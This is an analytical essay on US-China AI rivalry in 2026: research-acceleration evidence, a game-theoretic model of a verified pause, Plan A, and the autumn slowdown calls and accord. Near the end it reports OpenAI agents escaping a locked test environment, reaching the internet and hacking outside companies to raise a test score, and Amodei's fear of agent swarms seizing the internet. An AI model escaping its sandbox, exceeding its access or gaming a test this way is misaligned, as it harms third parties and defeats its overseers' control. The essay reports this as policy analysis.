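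An early lead can grow in three ways in this model. Better AI can speed up AI research, as in Chan and colleagues' loop. Wide use can produce data that improve the models, which leads to wider use. Or the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, which bring in more income. The third process can continue even if the technology spreads fairly freely, so it could widen the gap between two states whose best models were equally good.

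The simulations covered 4,000 combinations of assumptions. An advantage counted as decisive when the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs produced a decisive advantage, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly each side could adjust its investment. Faster AI research contributed to 96 per cent of those cases. Only 82 runs produced a decisive advantage through accumulation alone, nearly all of them by reinvesting in chips and data centres. The median time to a decisive advantage was about ten years with faster research, though some of those runs took only three, and about 14.5 years through accumulation alone.

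The 40 to 60 per cent is a share of the assumptions tried, so it is a poor guide to how likely the outcome is. A hundredfold gap is also an extreme standard. Two economies of equal size would reach it in ten years only if the ratio of their incomes rose by about 58 per cent every year, and no large economy has ever pulled away from another nearly that fast. The model tracks income and leaves out military power, alliances and all other countries, and the report presents its results as patterns, not forecasts.

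The simulations' results on late responses are more useful, because they depend less on the hundredfold standard. In the model, the follower acts only once it can see the gap in income. It can, among other things, slow the leader's research and restrict the resources the leader needs to expand. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, these measures prevented a decisive outcome in more than 90 per cent of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12 per cent of those driven by an intelligence explosion. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, because the gap had had less time to compound.

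The possibility that a small lead could grow gives a follower a reason to mind small relative losses that it could otherwise ignore. In the hypothetical deal between A and B, A was right to sign when the gap was going to close. If A cannot tell whether the gap will close or compound, and can act easily only before it finds out, refusing the deal protects it in case the gap compounds. The reasoning applies to both countries because, according to the report, China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI at scale might give it an advantage even without the best models.

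### Whether the acceleration has begun

The newest evidence is from November 2026, when Pistillo and colleagues collected figures that AI companies had published. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and it led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 working days of AI effort for each day of human work. These figures show that AI does much of the work, but not how much it speeds up the research.

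METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

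METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Staff told METR that the AI worked mainly as an assistant and did not yet make the most important contributions on its own. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If workers really were 12 times as productive and the company only twice as fast, something else would have to be holding the company back.

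METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR added that the earlier years may have been unusually slow and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate progress on real work.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a response printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the findings harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would hurt the company commercially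 and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could copy some of these methods, so part of its advantage from the speed-up may last only while they stay secret.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of rapid progress could help the sale. But METR's conclusions went further than the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have passed its early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

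Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors in early November that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

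Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded quickly in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculating that METR's figures imply a pace 1.7 times as fast because of AI (2^0.8). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

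Faster progress today does not prove that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a co-author of Chan's, came to see full automation soon as much more likely, but an intelligence explosion afterwards as only moderately more likely. Anthropic doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against economists who expected such a shortage to prevent any large speed-up. The shortage could still appear later. Some of the recent progress also came from new training methods that made AI easier to improve, and there is no guarantee of finding more.

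Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that AI is as capable in practice as on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the company's AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than forecast, and the gap is widening. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable figures, so he and METR studied different companies as well as different tasks. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that benchmark scores will translate quickly into automated research, but it is less direct evidence on whether Anthropic has sped up.

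Anthropic's own estimates had been rising before METR published. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 when it later released a smaller model. In the same month, Chan and colleagues thought that productivity gains from automation were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion but were probably getting close.

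Older evidence was weaker. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated in July that each researcher's output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, since people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In March Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks were also a poor guide to real productivity, and asked companies to record how researchers use their time and how much the company spends on computing compared with staff.

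If American developers really have doubled their pace and Chinese ones have not, the lead should be growing. Suppose the Americans were seven months ahead in October 2025 and only they sped up. A year later, Chinese developers would be where the Americans had been nine and a half months before, but at their old pace they would need 19 months to match the best American models of that date.

Estimates of the lead in autumn 2026 showed slight growth at most. Chinese developers may have sped up too, since they can use AI in their own research. METR's lower figure of 1.4 would also fit those estimates better, since it implies the lead grew to only about eight and a half months. But part of the acceleration METR found was in models that Anthropic had not released, so Beijing could not tell from public tests whether the American lead had started to grow.

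## A model of a US-China pause when the follower is six months behind

If automated research could turn a lead of months into a lasting one, both governments might gain by stopping before that happened. Each would need to know that the other had stopped, and to have time to react if it hadn't. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time they would have. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and an agreement to pause holds for about 19 months. Plan A, the proposal he tests, needs a five-year pause.

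### What Plan A asks of the two countries

Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, announced Plan A in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, which presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In the early 2030s companies keep building better AI under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In 2035 they stop at about the level of top human experts. They go on to superintelligence only in 2040, after using the AI they have to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

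Neither government has to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how each could check the other's compliance. The two governments would jointly control the few companies and factories that make AI chips. They would trace the chips already sold through customer records and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The forecasters think this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

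Alexander gives several reasons the pause can't last forever. Arms-control agreements tend to lapse, as New START did in 2026, and a secret project using the hidden chips might eventually succeed. Chips and methods also improve, until a few hidden machines could train dangerous AI and no inspector could find them all. A longer pause would also delay AI's help against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

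He expects China to accept because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The prospect of a tie is also the most likely reason for Washington to refuse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would least like to make. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This is Grieco's problem again. The plan's only real answer is that a race would be terrible for both countries, and that works only if the governments believe it.

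### Why a six-month lead allows a twelve-month halt

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies did not. Catching up would take longer than the lead suggests because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered, and during a pause American companies would produce nothing new to copy.

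Gan turns this into an equation. If $F$ is the leader's capability and $F_B$ the follower's, then in its simplest form the follower advances at the speed

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

where $a$ is what the follower achieves by its own research each month, and $\delta$ is the share of the capability gap that it closes each month by diffusion, meaning copying in the broad sense. In the full model $a$ also grows as the follower gets more chips and better AI.

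Call the gap $G$, and its size when the leader stops $G_0$. From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, $a + \delta G$, which gives

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

The gap reaches zero at the catch-up time

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower gains 3.4 units from its own research and 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap by copying. It starts at 16.6 units a month. If the leader was moving at that speed before the pause, its lead is about six months. The follower would also close the gap in about six months at that speed, but it takes longer because copying slows as the gap shrinks.

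| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 13 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in six months and needs another six to close the rest, so the catch-up time is twice the lead. If the follower copied nothing and did all its own research at a constant speed, the catch-up time would equal the lead.

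Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan inferred a share from the AI Futures Project's catch-up time of 12 months. With a lead of six months, that figure implies that copying supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. The share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. If Chinese developers depend more on their own research, as Graylin believes, they would catch up in much less than a year.

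A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it, because copying alone can't produce a better AI model than the one copied. In Gan's full model, the leader can keep up this pace with less than 1 per cent of its computing power. But the gap keeps shrinking, so the leader has less and less time to react.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

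In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone stops for 12 months to do safety research, and to 27 per cent if both stop for 12 months. So China's cooperation lowers the risk very little in the first year. It matters because the leader can't stop alone for longer than a year without losing its place, while a joint pause of 24 months brings the risk down to 7 per cent and one of 36 months to 2.3 per cent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reaches the same view without a model, arguing that a domestic pause may be enough for a short time if the United States has a large lead, but that with a small lead or none, the pause has to include China.

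These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. If the follower instead continues until it also finishes, the risk is 79 per cent with a 24-month joint pause and 94 per cent with a 12-month pause by the leader alone.

A leader's caution can increase the total risk. A legal cap on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own companies from 75 to 65 per cent, but when the follower is racing, the same cap raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader most near the end, so the follower catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

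### The payoffs from keeping or breaking an agreement

Gan gives both countries the same values. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

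If both states pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. In a *breakout*, one state advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond. The state that advances gains all the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the state that waited gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. In an open race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
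|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. Inspections may catch a state that cheats, in which case its rival restarts its own programme and both end up with a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would get only 0.6 if it waited.

If the chance of discovery is $p$, a state that cheats expects a payoff of $1.0p + 3.2(1-p)$, which is less than the 2.5 it gets from keeping to the pause once $p$ is above 32 per cent. Discovery must also come within the *response window*, the time a state has to answer a secret advance before it loses its position. When the follower cheats, Gan sets the window equal to the follower's catch-up time, less any delay in restarting, so it is 12 months at the start of the pause.

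If inspectors make $m$ discoveries a month on average, the chance that they catch a cheat within a window of $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. For that chance to reach 32 per cent, $mw$ has to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, $m$ has to be at least 0.032, so inspectors would have to find a secret project within 31 months on average.

This monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, where $m$ is the number of discoveries a month. Without that reduction, an agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that makes more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. At that rate, a window shorter than 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months, is too short to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

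A 32 per cent chance of discovery is a low standard, since a state that cheated would succeed about two times in three. The states in Gan's model accept this because they care only about their average payoff, and cheating gains nothing on average. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching its rival within the year would need 0.19 discoveries a month. That would cost it 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Governments that think their survival is at stake would probably want a chance closer to 90 per cent than to 32.

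### Why the agreement fails after month 18.9

A pause stops research, but in Gan's model countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a country that cheats in the second year does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. In the worked example, its own research would produce 6.8 units a month instead of 3.4, and it would close the same gap of 100 in about eight months. Gan's full model gives 8.6 months.

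| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff from the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and each country's payoff from the agreement falls below the 1.0 it gets from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. The capability gap is the same as on the first day, so test scores would not show that the agreement was about to fail.

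A fixed standard for inspections stops being enough for the same reason. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project are quick enough at the start, but if the follower cheats at month 12, it overtakes the leader before the inspectors find the project.

How long the agreement holds depends heavily on the inputs, though it comes nowhere near five years in any of the following cases. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan studies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can start. If the leader takes two months to restart its research after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months, the agreement holds only to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors check it, the pause becomes safer and so worth more to each of them, and the agreement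 holds to month 25.5.

That doesn't defeat Plan A, because a cheating state in Gan's model has more resources than it would under Plan A. It secretly continues its ordinary research programme on a growing stock of chips. Under Plan A, auditors would send each new chip to an inspected site, so a secret project would have a small stock that hardly grew. If the auditors succeeded, the follower's catch-up time would fall much more slowly than in the table. Gan's pause also begins earlier than Plan A's, when AI can do all the work of software engineers rather than when it reaches the level of top experts.

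The growing stock would still matter if a government expelled the auditors and used all its chips. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could produce a very fast takeoff once an agreement ended. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement under which the two countries could destroy each other's chips if the deal collapsed. This would remove the danger Gan describes, provided both governments believed it would work.

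### When the two countries are more alike

In the main example, the follower's own research would run at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace if both had equally good AI. Gan then increases the follower's research capacity and reduces its copying, while keeping the lead at six months.

| Share of follower's progress from copying | Follower's research capacity relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start, months | Last month the agreement holds |
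|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | never |
| None | 1 (equal computing power) | 4.4 | never |

A follower with equal computing power needs only 4.4 months to cover what took the leader six, because it has more chips now than the leader had then. When there is no copying, the catch-up time at the start of the pause is

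$$T = 12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{1 - 2^{-L/12}}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $L$ is the lead in months and $\kappa$ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's. With $L$ at 6 and $\kappa$ at 1, $T$ is 4.4. To deter this follower, inspectors would need 0.086 discoveries a month, about 2.7 times as many as in the main example and more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would bring the shortest workable window down to about 3.4 months, and an agreement could then begin.

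The first row of the table probably overstates the American advantage, even if the last rows seem remote from the real rivalry. By Abiri's figures, China had about a tenth of American AI computing power in 2024. If Chinese researchers are as good as American ones and use the same share of their chips for research, the square-root rule gives them 32 per cent of American research capacity, not 13. An agreement would then last between two and a half and eight months.

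The same formula gives some support to Anthropic's wish for a longer lead, because a longer lead gives the leader more time to find out that its rival is cheating. An agreement can begin only if the lead is at least 11.6 months against a follower with equal computing power, 7.3 months against one with half as much, and 4.9 months against one with a quarter as much.

But a longer lead would probably also give the leader a larger share of control if the two raced, which would leave the follower with less to gain from the agreement and more reason to cheat. If the leader would get 55 per cent of the control instead of 50, the agreement in the main example holds only until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. Gan varies the lead and the shares separately, so his results don't show which effect would be larger.

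If the two countries have equal capability, a cheat is ahead from the first day, so what matters is how large a lead it needs for a decisive advantage. If six months of full-speed progress are enough, no agreement can begin, because inspectors need 6.9 months. If the decisive lead is nine months, the agreement holds until month 5.7. If it is twelve, a cheat needs 12 months to gain it at the start of the pause but only seven a year later, when it has more chips, so the agreement holds until month 12.4.

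The leader could cheat as well. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that time instead shrinks as the leader's chips multiply, and 12 months of full-speed progress are decisive, the agreement between leader and follower also ends at month 12.4.

### How much a breakout would win

Some people argue that short leads make cooperation easier because a state a few months behind has little to fear from its rival. Gan's results on similar countries suggest the opposite, because the closer two countries are, the less time each has to respond to cheating. Both effects can be real, since a short lead makes being ahead less useful but getting ahead in secret easier. Gan's model includes only the second effect. In his game, a successful breakout wins all 4 points of control, however brief the cheater's advantage.

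The conclusion is very sensitive to how much of the control a breakout wins. If it won 70 per cent instead of all of it, its payoff would be 0.8 × (1 + 2.8) − 0.8 = 2.24. That is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement, so neither state would cheat even without inspectors. The break-even share is about 78 per cent. Someone who believes that a lead of a few months can't be turned into lasting power should therefore reject the payoff of 3.2 and the need for most of the monitoring, which depends on it.

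Gan also concedes that the follower's breakout is not decisive if all that counts is being first to build AI better than all human scientists. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year. After that it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts, its computing power has doubled six times and its research runs eight times as fast as before. It makes what would have been 18 months of progress in less than four, and reaches the milestone first, at month 39.6.

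This supports the view that cheating by a weak follower is nothing to worry about, but it offers little reassurance when the two countries are evenly matched. A cheating country with as much computing power as its rival could finish first. Even if a breakout is decisive only when it completes all 18 months of progress, an agreement between equals fails after month 22.8.

The concession also leaves out anything a state could do while it was temporarily ahead. Gan says his game describes stakes in which a brief capability lead is valuable in itself, because a state can use it before either side reaches the end. Hacking fits that description well, but conquering a nuclear power does not.

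### Inputs that Gan assumed

Gan acknowledges that little of this is measured. He writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so he doesn't try to estimate them. He chose the cost of monitoring, the chances of catastrophe in the game, the follower's 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, and the growth rate of computing power himself. The six-month lead is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. The year to catch up, the 18 months of full-speed progress and the 75 per cent risk also come from the AI Futures Project, which drafted its proposals in "the better part of a week" and offered the risk figures only as an example.

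The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that monitoring uses resources but exposes no military or commercial secrets. Both simplifications make an agreement look easier. On the other hand, the states play the game only once, and repeated chances to renew the agreement might give each of them more reason to keep it. The direction of the main result is more reliable than any of the dates. In every variant where the states have any time to respond at the start, they have less two years later.

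One of Gan's checks weakens the link between fear of AI and cooperation. The game puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent, but the rest of his model puts it at 80. At 80 per cent, the leader's payoff from restarting the race after catching a cheat would be 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while its payoff from waiting would never be below zero. The leader would therefore let the cheat go ahead, and because the cheat knows this, inspectors can't deter it. The threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from full-speed development is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. Governments would have to fear AI enough to pay for inspectors, but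 not so much that they would never carry out the threat.

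## The US-China talks and the calls to slow down in autumn 2026

Gan's model starts with two governments that are willing to let inspectors in. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks. Neither government announced any limit on the AI it would build. At the time, most estimates put the American lead at about half a year, and more than a thousand people who build AI had asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown.

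### What AI company staff asked for in July

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skill. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said developers might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

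A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and soon more than 1,300. SmarterX, a consulting firm, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories.

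Nobody who signed the open letter promised to slow down. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Asking for tools first still avoids most of the relative-gains problem, because neither country would lose its position by developing better ways to check what a rival is training. Without them, neither could trust the other to slow down.

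### How far Amodei thinks the United States can slow down

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had worked as a group against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

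Amodei wanted every leading company to let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei did not propose halting training.

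Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks this would be a "grave danger" because China would take safety risks that American companies avoid and might come to "militarily dominate democracies".

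Under this rule, a lead of six and a half months would allow American companies to stop for that long or work at half speed for thirteen months, assuming that Chinese developers keep up their old pace. Either way, the American companies would reach any given level of AI about six and a half months later than otherwise. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, which is roughly two to four times as long as the lead allows.

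His plan looks better if Chinese developers would slow down too. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow the Americans. In the worked example from Gan's model, if the United States slowed to half speed, China would never overtake it. The capability gap would shrink by nearly two-thirds, and the lead would settle at about four and a half months. But that example relies on a guess that copying supplies about four-fifths of China's progress.

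The effect on the US lead also depends on how companies slow down. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to cut the lead substantially, but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in ability multiplies the computing power needed, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall behind less than one might expect. Holding finished models back for longer safety tests might even preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But delaying releases would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because companies could still build more capable agents internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test.

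The American lead, which limits how long companies could slow down, is also hard to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Someone would have to decide when American companies had used up their lead. Published estimates of it differ by several months, so companies that wanted to stop slowing down could choose the shortest.

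Amodei would make more room by lengthening the lead, through the tighter chip controls that Anthropic asked for in May and better protection against theft of model weights. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he expects the dangerous swarms in 6 to 12 months, so most of the extra room would come too late to help with them.

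As with Anthropic's May plan, it is unclear how much the measures would add to the lead. Even the present gap in computing power is uncertain. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one, while 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one.

### What he asks of China

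Amodei does not expect China to accept a general slowdown. Kumari describes a range of possible agreements: a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, joint testing for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He considers a broad agreement to limit the rate of AI development much harder, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. Any deal would need strong verification, or would have to be so limited that cheating could not give one side an existential military advantage.

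This is close to Powell's view of when relative gains matter. A ban on a particular use can survive some cheating if the cheater gains little from it, but a general slowdown can't unless one believes that a lead of several months is useless. Amodei clearly doesn't believe that, so his caution about a general agreement follows from his view of what a lead can do.

The offer is a poor one for Beijing. The United States would slow down only as far as it could while staying ahead, and it would tighten the controls that keep China behind during the talks. Salib, who had proposed a joint laboratory with Goldstein after R1, makes this objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). He thinks China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. A threat might make refusing worse for China,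 but it would also give China more reason to build its own chips, as Ding and Reinsch have warned.

Amodei's language may not help either. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that one can't expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more opposed to cooperating against common threats. But the study was about voters, not leaders, and Chinese leaders probably care more about chips than about how Amodei describes China.

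Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains what it means to lead, or how a slightly better model would let China dominate anyone. He is right that Amodei moves too quickly from model quality to military power. He accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will stay obedient once China has it, but this seems unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes warns that Chinese projects would risk misalignment. Bauschard also worries that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a "closing window", which would give it a motive for preventive action.

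### How Chinese officials described the problem

The state-backed Global Times, which does not formally speak for the government, gave the harshest reply. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes its claim that Amodei wanted to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The editorial added that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". So the newspaper accepted that people could lose control of AI, and used that danger to argue against American restrictions.

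China's foreign ministry was milder. It posted on X that AI needed an "open, inclusive" approach and urged others to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. This fits China's position since Premier Li proposed a world AI organisation in 2025. Its leaders want global rules and control of the risks, but also faster development and self-reliance in technology.

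China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the most detailed account of the country's fears about AI in an article published the day after Amodei's essay. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, for example by spreading political rumours on a massive scale with faked audio and video. He also named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws.

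Chen and Amodei both worry about AI that hacks, but Chen mainly fears people who would use it against the Chinese state, while Amodei also fears AI that acts on its own. Both governments could agree to talk about hacking by criminals or terrorists. Agreement about political rumours seems less likely, since Washington would regard much of what Beijing calls political rumours as free speech.

### The September summit and the White House accord

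President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He blamed exaggerated fears on "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". Eleven days later, he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington.

On 25 September the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the talks (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). A day later Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

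On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

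| Date | Step | What anyone committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Open letter | Nothing. Staff asked Washington to support work on tools for pacing |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Anthropic would admit outside evaluators |
| 25 September | Summit announcements | The two governments would keep a channel for AI incidents and go on talking |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six American companies would adopt internal controls and outside audits, voluntarily |

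No step in the table required the United States or China to train a smaller model, sell or buy different chips, or wait for the other. A state that reports an accident does give up some secrecy, but it can decide what to report. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, and it covers only American companies.

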